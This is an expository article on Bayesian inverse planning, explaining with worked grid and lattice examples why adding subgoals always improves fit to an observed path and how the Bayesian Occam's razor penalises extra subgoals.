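# The Bayesian Occam's razor in inferring subgoals from an agent's path

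## How an observer infers a goal from a path

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to bring about from how it moves or acts. Philosophers and psychologists have long described this task in words. Since 2006, a group of cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has also described it mathematically, treating the observer as someone who uses Bayes' rule to reason about a planner. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrated the main difficulty with a commuter who goes home from work by a fairly direct route, with an occasional small detour. The commuter probably has one constant goal, getting home, and the detours are chance, but they may instead be errands, such as a stop at the market one day and at the post office another. An errand becomes more believable if the person regularly goes a few blocks out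 of the way at the same spot and time of day. It becomes more believable still if the person sometimes starts from a doctor's office or an off-site meeting and still passes through that spot, however far away that spot is.

An observer can explain any random deviation in an agent's path by adding a subgoal. A hypothesis with more subgoals can therefore fit the path more closely, but it risks overfitting, so closeness of fit can't be the only criterion for how many subgoals to infer. Bayesian inference also has a built-in preference for simpler hypotheses, called the Bayesian Occam's razor.

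A *path* here is the finite sequence of positions an observer sees an agent pass through. A *simple goal* is a single end state the agent tries to reach as efficiently as it can. A *complex goal* is an end state plus one or more *subgoals*, which are places or states the agent intends to pass through first. For the commuter, "home" is a simple goal, "home by way of the market" is a complex goal, and the market is the subgoal.

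### A town reduced to a grid

To keep the calculations manageable, Baker and colleagues used a small world, a grid 17 squares wide and eight or nine high. It was seen from above, with walls in some places and a small moving circle for the agent. The *state* consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals at one moment. The agent has nine *actions*. It can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way.

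Each action has a *cost*. The cost of a step is the distance it covers, which is 1 for a straight step and √2 (about 1.41) for a diagonal one. Staying put also has a cost of 1, so waiting adds to the total. The costs stop once the agent reaches its goal, so a rational agent will take the shortest path there.

A situation with this structure is a *Markov decision problem*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the costs or rewards along the way. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In the grid, every move succeeds, so chance doesn't affect where the agent lands. In golf, another of the paper's examples, the same swing with the same club can leave the ball in different places, and each stroke costs 1.

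### A planner that makes mistakes

Solving a Markov decision problem means finding a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every state. To infer a goal from a path, the observer needs to assume a policy that usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one. If the observer assumed that a commuter always takes the best route home, a single stray step would have probability zero under that goal, and the observer would have to conclude that the commuter was not going home at all.

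The models get this from a quantity called Q. For a given goal, the Q of an action in a state is minus the total cost the agent should expect if it takes that action now and then carries on to the goal. Good actions have a Q closer to zero. The policy turns these values into probabilities:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β Q)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each action is its exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is usually called the softmax or the Boltzmann policy. The parameter β is the agent's *determinism*, or how reliably it takes the best action.

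Suppose the goal lies three squares due east with nothing in between, and, to keep the arithmetic short, suppose the agent can only step east, north-east or north. Stepping east costs 1 and leaves 2 to go, a total of 3. Stepping north-east costs 1.41 and leaves one diagonal and one straight step, a total of 3.83. Stepping north costs 1 and leaves 3.41, a total of 4.41. The Q values are −3, −3.83 and −4.41, and the policy gives these probabilities:

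| Step | Total cost | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| North-east | 3.83 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| North | 4.41 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

At β = 0 the agent moves at random. At β = 0.5 it favours the step towards the goal but still takes one of the two worse steps more than half the time. At β = 5 it hardly ever takes a worse step. The probabilities depend only on the differences in cost between actions. Each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability, relative to that of the best action, by e^β, which is about 1.6 when β is 0.5, about 7.4 when β is 2, and about 148 when β is 5.

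The table is based on the simplifying assumption that the agent takes the shortest route after the first step. Baker's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, instead defines Q as the expected cost if the agent continues with the same noisy policy. A noisy agent should expect to stray again, so its expected cost is higher than the shortest distance. Defining Q this way is circular because Q and the policy depend on each other. A standard algorithm called value iteration solves for Q by starting from a guess and repeatedly updating the value of every state until the values stop changing.

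Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe began this line of work with *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2006), in which they described the policy as a "soft" principle of rationality. The policy allows for bad planning and for deviations that the observer cannot explain, and β sets how much deviation it allows. A high β fits a shortest path very well and a wandering one very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely.

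### From the path back to the goal

So far the reasoning runs forwards, from a goal to the steps an agent will probably take. The observer has the steps and wants the goal, and Bayes' rule turns the reasoning round:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the path. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed path given the goal, which the observer computes by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the observer sees the path. Baker and colleagues call this procedure *inverse planning* because the observer runs a model of rational planning backwards.

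Suppose the same three-action world has a second possible goal. Goal A is still three squares east of the start. Goal B is three squares east and three squares north, so the best way to B is along the diagonal. The observer thinks A and B are equally likely and takes β to be 2. The agent steps east. That step has probability 0.80 if the goal is A and 0.19 if it is B, so the posterior probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.81. A second step east has probability 0.80 under A and 0.13 under B, and the posterior probability of A rises to 0.96.

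An observer who thought the agent noisier would learn less from the same two steps. With β at 0.5, the posterior for A rises to 0.61 after the first step and 0.73 after the second. An observer with β at 2 who initially thought B four times as likely as A would also end less sure of A, at 0.86 rather than 0.96. How surprising a detour looks therefore depends on what the observer already assumed about the agent as well as on the path.

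When a goal is complex, the agent's position alone no longer determines what it should do, because a commuter outside the market should act differently before and after shopping. Baker's thesis represents a complex goal as an ordered list of states, with the end state last, and divides the path into segments. Until the agent first reaches the subgoal, each step gets the probability it would have if the subgoal were the only goal. After that, each step's probability is calculated in the same way from the next state on the list. A turn towards the market can therefore be the best step for someone stopping there on the way home, though it would be a poor one for someone simply going home. Multiplying the probabilities of the segments gives the likelihood of the whole path, and Bayes' rule then applies as before.

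### Predicting a path nobody has seen

Once the observer has a posterior over goals, it can serve to predict what the agent will do from somewhere else. The observer works out how probable a new path would be under each goal, weights each answer by the posterior probability of that goal, and adds them up:

P(new path | old path) = Σ P(new path | goal) × P(goal | old path)

where the sum runs over all the goals under consideration. This assumes that the agent keeps the same goal from one occasion to the next.

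In the example, suppose the agent starts again from a square three north of its first starting point and can step east, south-east or south. Goal B lies due east of this square, and goal A lies on the diagonal to the south-east. If the observer gives A a probability of 0.96, the predicted probabilities for the first step are about 0.60 for south-east, 0.21 for east and 0.19 for south. South-east is the most likely step even though the observer has only seen the agent walk east. A prediction based only on the agent's past steps would be east again.

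Baker and colleagues emphasised in 2006 that a model can handle a new wall or starting point if it computes afresh what a sensible agent would do. Earlier programs for recognising plans typically stored which action goes with which situation, which helps little when the surroundings change unexpectedly. Experimenters can also ask someone to predict a route to find out whether they have inferred a subgoal, without asking about subgoals. If the commuter's goal is only to get home, the predicted route from the doctor's office should be direct, but if the market is part of the goal, the route should bend towards it.

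### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied much of the groundwork. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and the like to them. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. It assumes that the agent is rational and so will tend to do whatever best achieves its desires, given its beliefs.

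In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that one-year-olds take a *teleological stance*, which makes no reference to minds. It relates an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation by assuming that actions reach goal states by the most efficient means available. The grid-world models have the same structure. They do not represent the agent's beliefs separately, because they assume that the agent can see the whole map.

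According to the 2006 paper, Gergely and Csibra's account lacked degrees of confidence because it treated the inference as something close to logical deduction. Yet Csibra and Gergely, in *'Obsessed with goals'*, also argued that getting from an action to a goal is an inverse problem, which an observer can solve only with further assumptions. The Bayesian models make such assumptions explicit, as a cost function, a value of β and a prior over goals. Whether people share them is a separate question. In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues never told participants what a step cost the agent. They thought it plausible that people already have such knowledge, and left the direct test to later research. The equations also don't settle whether people hold a theory of how rational agents behave or imagine what they would do in the agent's place, and the 2009 paper allows either reading.

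The mathematics is closely related to *inverse reinforcement learning*, a problem in computer science that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn how to act to collect the most reward in an unfamiliar environment. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's behavior and tries to find the reward it is pursuing. Baker and colleagues described their own framework as similar in spirit, but argued that the goals people attribute to each other have more structure than the reward functions in conventional inverse reinforcement learning, a difference that matters for the commuter. These goals are usually about objects or other agents, and they may include subgoals or a preferred route.

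The 2006 paper included both simple and complex goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, added goals that change along the way. In 2008, Baker, Noah Goodman and Tenenbaum studied agents that chase or flee from one another. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended the approach in *Help or Hinder* to agents that help or obstruct each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* appeared the same year.

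## Why adding subgoals always improves the fit to a finite path

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2009 that more complex goals "can always fit an observed behavior better than simpler goals". Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because a badly placed subgoal makes the fit worse and some paths leave no room for improvement. But a more careful version is true and has a short proof for worlds like the grid. The proof and worked numbers below are illustrations, not results from the 2009 paper.

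### The exact claim

*Fit* here means likelihood at a fixed value of β. This is a stricter measure than consistency, since a great many goals are consistent with almost any path. In Baker and colleagues' 2006 experiment, a mouse's direct runs to a piece of cheese all crossed the same unmarked point, so passing through that point could have been part of its goal. Michini and How gave a more extreme case in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every state is equally rewarding, every action is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with that explanation. But its likelihood is low, because the softmax rule gives each of the nine available actions a probability of 1/9 at every step.

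Suppose an observer has watched an agent travel all the way to its end state and is considering a goal with some number of subgoals, perhaps none. The observer can add another subgoal in the right place without lowering the likelihood, and can keep doing so until every square on the path is a subgoal. The best goal with three subgoals therefore fits at least as well as the best goal with two. Because the path is finite, the process ends with a finite list of subgoals.

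The right place for an added subgoal is always somewhere on the path. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) gives a likelihood of zero to any path that misses a subgoal or reaches the subgoals in the wrong order. If the commuter gets home without going near the market, "home by way of the market" is ruled out.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) treats missed subgoals less strictly. It considers an agent that is heading for a goal, gets distracted, and then returns to its original plan. If subgoals may lie off the path, the observer can explain the distracted stretch by a place the agent headed towards but never reached. This explanation can be more compact than a chain of subgoals along the path but, as the proof shows, it can't fit better.

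### A proof, one step at a time

The proof assumes that every move succeeds and that the agent never stands still. As in the three-action examples, Q is an *optimal value*, calculated as if the agent takes the best route after its next step.

Suppose the agent is at square x and steps to square y. It could instead have stepped to some other square, z. Write c(y) and c(z) for the costs of these two steps, and d(z, g) for the cost of the cheapest route from z to a goal g. The extra cost of the alternative, compared with the step the agent took, is

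extra cost under g = [c(z) + d(z, g)] − [c(y) + d(y, g)]

This can be negative, if the agent took a poor step. The softmax rule depends only on such differences, so the probability of the observed step is

P(step to y | g) = 1 / Σ exp(−β × extra cost under g)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The observed step has an extra cost of zero and contributes 1 to the sum. The larger the extra costs of the alternatives, the more probable the observed step.

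Now let the agent's immediate target be y itself, the square it is about to enter. The distance from y to the target is then zero, and the expression becomes

extra cost under y = c(z) + d(z, y) − c(y)

The *triangle inequality* says that the cheapest route from z to g can't cost more than going from z to y and then from y to g:

d(z, g) ≤ d(z, y) + d(y, g)

Subtracting d(y, g) from both sides gives d(z, g) − d(y, g) ≤ d(z, y). Moving to z instead of y therefore adds no more distance when the target is g than when it is y. This holds for every alternative z, so the observed step is at least as probable with the next square, y, as the target as with any other target. Walls make no difference, because d measures the shortest route around them.

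The same argument extends from one step to a whole path. Given any goal, the observer can insert the first square the agent enters as a new first subgoal. This makes the first step at least as probable as before. The probabilities of the later steps stay the same, because the agent reaches the new subgoal in one step and then has the same targets as before. If that square is already the first subgoal, the observer can insert the next square instead, and so on along the path. Once every visited square is a subgoal, each step has the highest probability that any target could give it, so no goal fits the path better.

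The proof relies on optimal values, which Michini and How used. Šošić and colleagues also used optimal values when describing that model, but with a reward at the goal that shrinks with distance instead of travel costs. The noisy-policy costs in Baker's thesis are not shortest distances and need not obey the triangle inequality, so the proof as it stands does not apply to Baker's models, though these costs approach the shortest distances as β rises.

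The proof can also fail where moves have uncertain results. Suppose a golfer tees off with a driver, the club for the longest shots, and the ball dribbles into a pond just ahead. Someone aiming for the pond would have chosen a club for shorter shots. If an observer saw which club the golfer picked, adding a subgoal at the pond makes that choice harder to explain.

### How large the improvement can be

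Suppose the agent is in an open part of the grid, with all nine actions available, and its goal is at least two squares due east. The table gives the probability of a step straight towards the goal and of a stray step north. The last column gives the probability of either step when it leads to a subgoal.

| β | Step east, simple goal | Step north, simple goal | Either step, next square as subgoal |
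|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |

Placing a subgoal on the very next square improves the fit to a step east, even if the agent was already going the right way, because it makes the two neighbouring diagonal steps longer detours. If the goal is far to the east, a step north-east still makes progress, and the path is only 0.83 longer than with a step east. If the goal is the very next square, a step north-east overshoots it and the agent has to come back, which makes the path 1.41 longer. The extra path lengths for the other six actions don't change.

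These small gains multiply. If an agent walks ten squares due east and stops, then at β = 2 the simple goal gives its path a probability of about 0.0075. A goal with a subgoal at each of the nine squares in between gives it 0.035, nearly five times as much, even though the path was already optimal for the simple goal.

Sometimes the gain is exactly zero. At β = 2, a diagonal step towards a goal on the same diagonal has a probability of 0.55, whether or not the square it lands on is a subgoal. The triangle inequality becomes an equality here because, from each of the other squares the agent could have stepped to, one of the shortest routes to the goal already passes through that square.

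Subgoals improve the fit most at stray steps. At β = 2, a subgoal makes the step north about 20 times as probable, and at β = 5, about 1,200 times. An observer who believes the agent is reliable can therefore improve the fit more by adding a subgoal than one who expects the agent to wander. Šošić and colleagues made the related point that the choice of β strongly affects how finely Michini and How's model divides behaviour into subgoals.

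The last column of the table also gives the maximum probability of each step at a given β. No list of subgoals can make a straight step in the open more probable than 0.72 at β = 2 or 0.99 at β = 5, because a noisy agent might stray even on its way to an adjacent square. For diagonal steps the limits are lower, 0.55 and 0.90, because going round by two straight steps is only slightly longer. If the observer can also choose β, these limits disappear. When every visited square is a subgoal, each observed step is the single best action, so raising β can bring the likelihood of any path arbitrarily close to 1.

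### Counting paths on a lattice

Counting paths in a simpler world shows the whole effect. An agent travels from (0,0) to (5,5) on a lattice, moving one unit right or up at each step. There are 252 such paths, each with five steps right and five up. Suppose the agent picks one at random, so that each path has a likelihood of 1/252 under the simple goal of reaching (5,5). If the agent also has a subgoal, it picks a random shortest path to the subgoal, then a random shortest path from there to (5,5).

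The central staircase goes right, up, right, up and so on, and its middle point is (3,2). There are 10 shortest paths from the start to that point and 10 from there to the end, so 100 of the 252 paths pass through it. With (3,2) as a subgoal, the staircase has a likelihood of 1/100. A subgoal at (1,1) gives a lower likelihood of 1/140, because 2 × 70 = 140 paths pass through that point. Every other intermediate point on the staircase gives a likelihood between these two. Any single subgoal on this path therefore raises its likelihood by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, and any subgoal off the path reduces it to zero.

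Adding more subgoals, each time in the best places, gives this:

| Subgoals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the staircase | 1/252 | 1/100 | 1/54 | 1/27 | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

With nine subgoals, one for each point between the start and the end, the agent has no choices left, so the likelihood of the path is 1. The likelihood can get this high here because the agent never takes a wasteful step. It only chooses randomly among the shortest paths, and enough subgoals leave just one.

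Some paths need far fewer subgoals. Suppose the agent goes along the bottom edge to (5,0) and then straight up. Only one shortest path passes through that corner, so a single subgoal there raises the likelihood from 1/252 to 1. The staircase improves much less with its best single subgoal. This fits the intuition that someone who goes all the way to a corner before turning probably had a reason. But the observer chose the corner after seeing the path, so a fair assessment has to average over the other places the subgoal might have been.

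### Why the best fit can be a bad explanation

Each of the 252 paths has its own nine-subgoal goal, so an observer who always chose the goal with the highest likelihood would conclude that the agent meant to take exactly the path it took. If the agent was really choosing at random, the observer would be wrong every time and could not detect the error from any single path.

This is *overfitting*, which means choosing an explanation so flexible that it reproduces the accidents in the data as well as any pattern. Overfitting makes predictions worse. Suppose the agent took the staircase by chance and starts from (0,0) again. The observer with nine subgoals is certain it will repeat the staircase, but the chance of that is only 1 in 252. If the agent takes any other path, the observer will have given that path zero probability.

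A new starting point makes the mistake more obvious. Suppose the agent starts at (5,0), directly below its end state, and can now also move left and down. The simple goal predicts five steps straight up. The nine-subgoal goal predicts that the agent will first go four steps left to (1,0), where its accidental staircase began, and then climb through every point on the list, for a total of 13 steps.

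Curve fitting has the same problem. A polynomial of high enough degree passes exactly through any set of measurements taken at different times, noise included, but it can swing wildly between and beyond them.

Nakahashi and colleagues tested a model that makes this mistake. They showed 29 people the paths of workers collecting items in a simulated warehouse on the way to a delivery point. Each job had one or more lists of required items, and workers could also pick up an unlisted item if it added no steps to their route. After seeing eight paths for a job, participants inferred how many lists it had and what was on each. The researchers compared these answers with those of several models, including a "Copy model" that took the longest possible list of subgoals from each path, as if the worker had meant to collect every item on the way. The Copy model's correlation with people's answers was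 0.495, compared with 0.973 for a Bayesian model that accounted for how likely each item was to be on the path by coincidence.

One job required only item 5, but every path included at least one other item as well. People mostly inferred that the list was just item 5, and so did the Bayesian model, while the alternative models inferred more lists than they needed. Participants had learned the rules of the warehouse beforehand, so they had reason to expect coincidences. The result shows that people can discount accidental subgoals when they know that accidents happen. It is weaker evidence about people who haven't learned such rules, such as someone watching a stranger in the street.

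Overfitting is also a practical problem for programs that learn from demonstrations. Michini and How's method sorts the observed actions into groups and assigns each group its own subgoal, so in principle every action could have a separate subgoal. A prior that favours fewer groups limits the number. Šošić and colleagues described the method as "overly prone to demonstration noise", arguing that this prior wasn't enough because it doesn't account for when and where the actions took place. It therefore treats one stray step in the middle of a steady walk much like the start of a move towards a new subgoal.

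## How Bayesian inference penalises extra subgoals

A Bayesian observer judges a goal by its prior probability as well as by its fit to the path, and an extra subgoal can lower that prior in two ways. The observer may apply an *explicit* penalty, which is optional, by assuming that commuters with errands are less common than commuters going straight home. Even an observer who expects an errand applies an *implicit* penalty, because the probability of an errand has to be divided among the market, the post office and everywhere else the commuter might stop, so any particular errand gets only a small share.

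Baker and colleagues built both penalties into their 2006 model, in which every complex goal had exactly one subgoal. There are far more pairs of subgoal and end state than end states alone, so each complex goal had a small share of the prior. The researchers also favoured simple goals by a constant factor, because they considered goals about the route possible but unlikely in advance.

The 2007 version by Baker and colleagues makes the two penalties easier to tell apart. The agent has a complex goal with probability κ and a simple goal with probability 1 − κ, and all goals of the same type are equally likely. The explicit penalty depends on κ and vanishes at κ = 0.5, while the implicit penalty depends on the number of places where a subgoal could be. With N places, each possible subgoal gets a prior of κ/N. There are about N^k ordered lists of k subgoals, so each list gets roughly 1/N^k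 of the probability the observer gives to goals of that length.

### The odds of a subgoal

Suppose the observer has watched the agent reach its end state and wants to know whether it had a subgoal on the way. For a subgoal at a particular place v, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior κ/N by the likelihood P(path | subgoal v). Adding this up over all N places gives κ times the average likelihood. The simple goal gets (1 − κ) × P(path | simple goal). Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior odds of a complex goal:

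odds = κ/(1 − κ) × (1/N) Σ P(path | subgoal v) ÷ P(path | simple goal)

The average in the middle is the *marginal likelihood* of the class of complex goals. The previous section measured fit by the likelihood of the best subgoal alone, whereas this average also includes all the places that the agent never went near, most of which contribute nothing.

The factor 1/N can be interpreted in two ways. In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues described a trade-off between the higher likelihood of a goal that explains more of the path and the lower prior of a goal with more subgoals. This makes 1/N part of each goal's prior. Statisticians more often compare whole classes of hypotheses, which makes 1/N part of the average over each class. Both interpretations give the same answer as long as the observer counts the factor only once.

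### Why no class of goals can fit every path well

The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all possible paths must add up to 1, and so must the average of these probabilities over a class of hypotheses. So if the class of complex goals makes some paths more probable than the simple goal does, it must make others less probable.

On the lattice from the previous section, all 252 paths from (0,0) to (5,5) are equally likely under the simple goal, and a subgoal can be at any of the other 34 points. Suppose the observer thinks simple and complex goals are equally likely, so κ is 0.5 and there is no explicit penalty.

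The central staircase passes through nine of the 34 points. The gains in likelihood from subgoals at these nine add up to 19.1, and the other 25 contribute nothing. Dividing 19.1 by 34 gives odds of 0.56 for a subgoal. The simple goal is therefore nearly twice as probable, although every subgoal on the path fits better.

The path along the bottom edge to (5,0) and then straight up also passes through nine points. A subgoal at the corner makes this path 252 times as probable as it would be with no subgoal, and adding the ratios for the other eight points gives 373. Dividing by 34 gives odds of about 11 to 1 for a subgoal.

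| Path | Gain from the best subgoal | Total gain over 34 subgoals | Odds of a subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central staircase | 2.5 | 19.1 | 0.56 |
| Corner, cut by one square | 42 | 131 | 3.9 |
| Full corner | 252 | 373 | 11.0 |

Every path on this lattice has ten steps, so the corner path is not a detour. Under the simple goal, it and the staircase each have a probability of 1/252. The corner path is better evidence of a subgoal because one possible subgoal predicts that path and no other, while any single subgoal on the staircase leaves many other paths possible.

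Averaged over all 252 paths, the odds are exactly 1. They favour the simple goal for 194 paths and a subgoal for 58, and only four paths give odds above 3 to 1. If the agent is choosing at random, the observer will lean towards a subgoal 23% of the time but will seldom be confident. If the agent does have a subgoal, at a random location, it will take one of the 58 paths that favour a subgoal only 46% of the time, so after a single path the observer will miss slightly more than half of real subgoals.

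The implicit penalty on long lists of subgoals can be large, but it doesn't always favour the simple goal. Nine subgoals can raise the likelihood of the staircase from 1/252 to 1. But if each of the nine could be any of the 34 points, there are about 60 trillion lists, far too many for a 252-fold gain to offset. Most of those lists are impossible for an agent that only moves right and up, so an observer might reasonably consider only the 252 complete routes, with equal weight on each. One route then gives the path a likelihood of 1 and the other 251 give it 0, so the average is 1/252, the same as for the simple goal. From one path, this observer can't tell an agent that meant to take exactly that route from one that took it by chance. A second path or an explicit preference for simple goals would break the tie.

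### A prior that favours subgoals

The implicit penalty remains even when the observer expects subgoals. In the third of the 2009 experiments, about predicting an agent's next route, the value of κ that best matched people's judgements was 0.6. In the model, this makes a complex goal more likely overall than a simple one before the agent has moved. But the grid had 17 × 8 = 136 squares, and the model allowed a subgoal on any of them. Each possible subgoal therefore had a prior of 0.6/136, about 1/91 of the simple goal's prior of 0.4.

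Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. One *nat*, a unit of log-probability, corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. A factor of 91 is 4.5 nats, so a subgoal must improve the fit by more than 4.5 nats to become more probable than the simple goal. κ would have to be above 0.99 to remove that penalty altogether.

These figures assume that the agent picks at most one subgoal. The appendix to Baker's thesis gives a more general prior. With probability κ the agent picks a subgoal at random from all N squares, and after each one it picks another with the same probability. At κ = 0.6, the agent has no subgoals 40% of the time, one 24% of the time and two 14% of the time. Each further subgoal multiplies the prior of a particular goal by κ/N, which is 1/227 here. That is a penalty of 5.4 nats for one subgoal and 10.8 nats for two. No value of κ can remove the penalty, because κ/N is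 always less than 1/N. The third experiment allowed only zero or one subgoal. If that limit merely removed the longer lists from the general prior, 1/227 is the right figure for the experiment too.

The κ value of 0.6 is weak evidence of how often people expect subgoals. Baker found that the model matched people's judgements well for every κ from 0.05 to 0.95, as long as β was above 1.5. Changing κ mostly adds a constant to the log odds, and adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

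Whether 4.5 nats is a large penalty depends on how noisy the observer thinks the agent is. In the open-grid example from the previous section, if the observer assumes β = 5, a subgoal on the very next square makes a stray step north about 1,200 times as probable as the simple goal does. Even with 1/91 of the simple goal's prior, that subgoal is then about 13 times as probable after the step. With β = 2, the subgoal makes the step only 20 times as probable, and the simple goal remains between four and five times as probable as the subgoal. An observer who sets β too high, and so underestimates the agent's noise, will still infer subgoals the agent doesn't have.

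### Where the razor comes from

Baker and colleagues cited Jefferys and Berger (1992), *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, for the Bayesian Occam's razor. William Jefferys, an astronomer, and James Berger, a statistician, traced the idea to the British scientist Harold Jeffreys. In 1921, Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed an explicit penalty on complexity, giving a higher prior to laws with fewer adjustable parameters. Jeffreys later admitted that nobody had stated the rule precisely enough to give every law an exact prior.

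Jeffreys had a second measure of simplicity, based on significance tests, that didn't rely on the priors of the competing laws. According to Jefferys and Berger, Edwin Jaynes in 1979 and, independently, Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter in 1980 were apparently the first to recognise this as a form of Ockham's razor. Smith and Spiegelhalter called it "automatic". Jefferys and Berger added that it isn't fully automatic, because someone still has to decide what the more complex law predicts, which for subgoals means deciding where they could be.

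Their example of a sharp prediction uses coin tosses. A fair coin can produce any series, but a single tail rules out a two-headed coin. Ten heads in a row are certain with the two-headed coin and have a probability of 1/1,024 with the fair one. After ten heads, an observer who initially thought one coin in a thousand was two-headed would find the two explanations about equally likely. The corner on the lattice is similar. "Go to (5,5) by way of (5,0)" is longer than "go to (5,5)", but it makes a much sharper prediction. The average penalises it only because (5,0) is one of 34 places the observer might have named.

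The physicist David MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian interpolation*, applied the same reasoning to fitting curves to noisy data. He distinguished two levels of inference. The first finds the best-fitting curve of each type, and the second ranks the types by their marginal likelihood, which MacKay called the evidence. When the data pick out a fairly narrow range of parameter values, the marginal likelihood is approximately the likelihood of the best fit multiplied by an *Occam factor*, which is the width of that range divided by the width of the range that was possible beforehand.

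On the lattice, the Occam factor is the effective number of subgoals that fit as well as the best one, divided by 34. For the staircase, several subgoals fit about equally well, and the effective number is 7.6. Multiplying the Occam factor by the gain in fit gives odds of 2.52 × 7.6/34 = 0.56 for the extra subgoal. For the corner path, the effective number is only 1.5, so the penalty is larger, but the gain is 252 and the odds are about 11.

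MacKay also drew a well-known sketch of the effect, plotting the probability that each model gives to every possible data set. A simple model has a tall, narrow curve, and a complex model has a low, wide one. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, calculated a version of this plot for a small data-modelling problem.

The same arithmetic gives the length of a message. Suppose someone wants to tell a friend which path the agent took, using as few yes-or-no answers, or bits, as possible. Choosing one of 252 paths takes about 8.0 bits. The sender can instead name a subgoal first, which takes 5.1 bits because there are 34 possible places, and then say which path through it the agent took. Only one path goes through the corner, so naming the corner is enough, and the message shrinks from 8.0 bits to 5.1. For the staircase, the best subgoal leaves 100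 paths to choose from, and the message grows to 11.7 bits. A subgoal is worth adding if it shortens the description of the path by more bits than it takes to name the subgoal.

This is the *minimum description length* principle. In an exchange published as *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay treated the language of bits and the language of Occam factors as complementary. Description length and marginal likelihood don't match exactly here, because the message uses only one subgoal while the marginal likelihood counts all those that fit. This is why the corner path gets odds of 11 and not the 7.4 that a saving of 2.9 bits implies. Balasubramanian (1996), in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, argued that description length and Bayesian inference both approximate the same underlying measure of how complex a family of models is.

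### Does the penalty depend on how the observer draws the map?

If the penalty comes from counting places, it should depend on the grid spacing. Halving the spacing turns each square into four, which divides the prior of each subgoal by 4. The penalty per subgoal therefore rises by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, although the street and the commuter have not changed. On the grid with 136 squares, it would rise from 4.5 nats to 5.9. Repeated halving would increase it without limit.

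The lattice has this problem, but in a more complicated form. With half the spacing, the same journey takes 20 steps and has 184,756 possible paths and 119 possible subgoals. The odds for the central staircase fall only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.42, because the path also passes through more possible subgoals, 19 instead of nine. The odds for the corner path rise from 11 to about 1,900, because an agent that makes 20 random choices is much less likely to follow the edge by accident than one that makes ten. A finer grid can therefore make an observer more willing to infer a subgoal, because it changes the model of how the agent moves as well as the number of possible subgoals.

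The extra penalty can disappear if only the number of places changes. Suppose the market fills one square of the coarse grid and four of the fine one, and entering any of the four counts as a visit. Each small square has a quarter of the large square's prior, but four of them now fit, so "somewhere in the market" has the same prior as before. In MacKay's terms, the widths of the range that fits and the possible range grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The extra 1.39 nats come from specifying the subgoal more precisely than before, which the observer need not do if the agent only wants to reach the market.

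A related reply is that people don't consider every patch of pavement a possible subgoal. A commuter has more reason to stop at a shop or a friend's house than at an arbitrary paving stone. If only five places on the map are plausible subgoals, then at κ = 0.6 each has 0.3 times the prior of the simple goal, a penalty of 1.2 nats instead of 4.5. More generally, the observer can replace the equal weights of 1/N with larger weights for more likely places. The models in the 2009 paper didn't do this. In the first two experiments, only the three lettered goals could be end states, but every location was an equally likely subgoal, whether or not it had a landmark.

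This reply works only if the observer decides which places are plausible without looking at the path. If the observer sees the agent turn at a lamp post and then decides that people tend to visit lamp posts, the observer wrongly avoids the penalty for an extra subgoal.

Observers could also learn the weights from experience. The 2006 paper suggested that the prior may have to be learned, and the 2009 paper sketched a *hierarchical* model for learning it. At the upper level, the observer infers what kind of goals agents have in a given setting, and at the lower level, which goal a particular agent has. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable all the paths in each experiment were under three models: one with a single goal, one with goals that can change along the way, and one with subgoals. They averaged over the possible goals and over parameters such as β and κ.

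| Log marginal likelihood (nats) | Single-goal model | Changing-goal model | Subgoal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | −773.6 | −641.9 | −651.6 |
| Experiment 2 | −1118.5 | −832.4 | −860.1 |
| Experiment 3 | −457.2 | −294.3 | −236.5 |

In each experiment, the model with the highest marginal likelihood also best matched people's judgements, as one would expect if participants learned from the displays which kind of goal to look for. This evidence is indirect, because the analysis scores each experiment's paths as a whole and doesn't track how any participant's expectations change.

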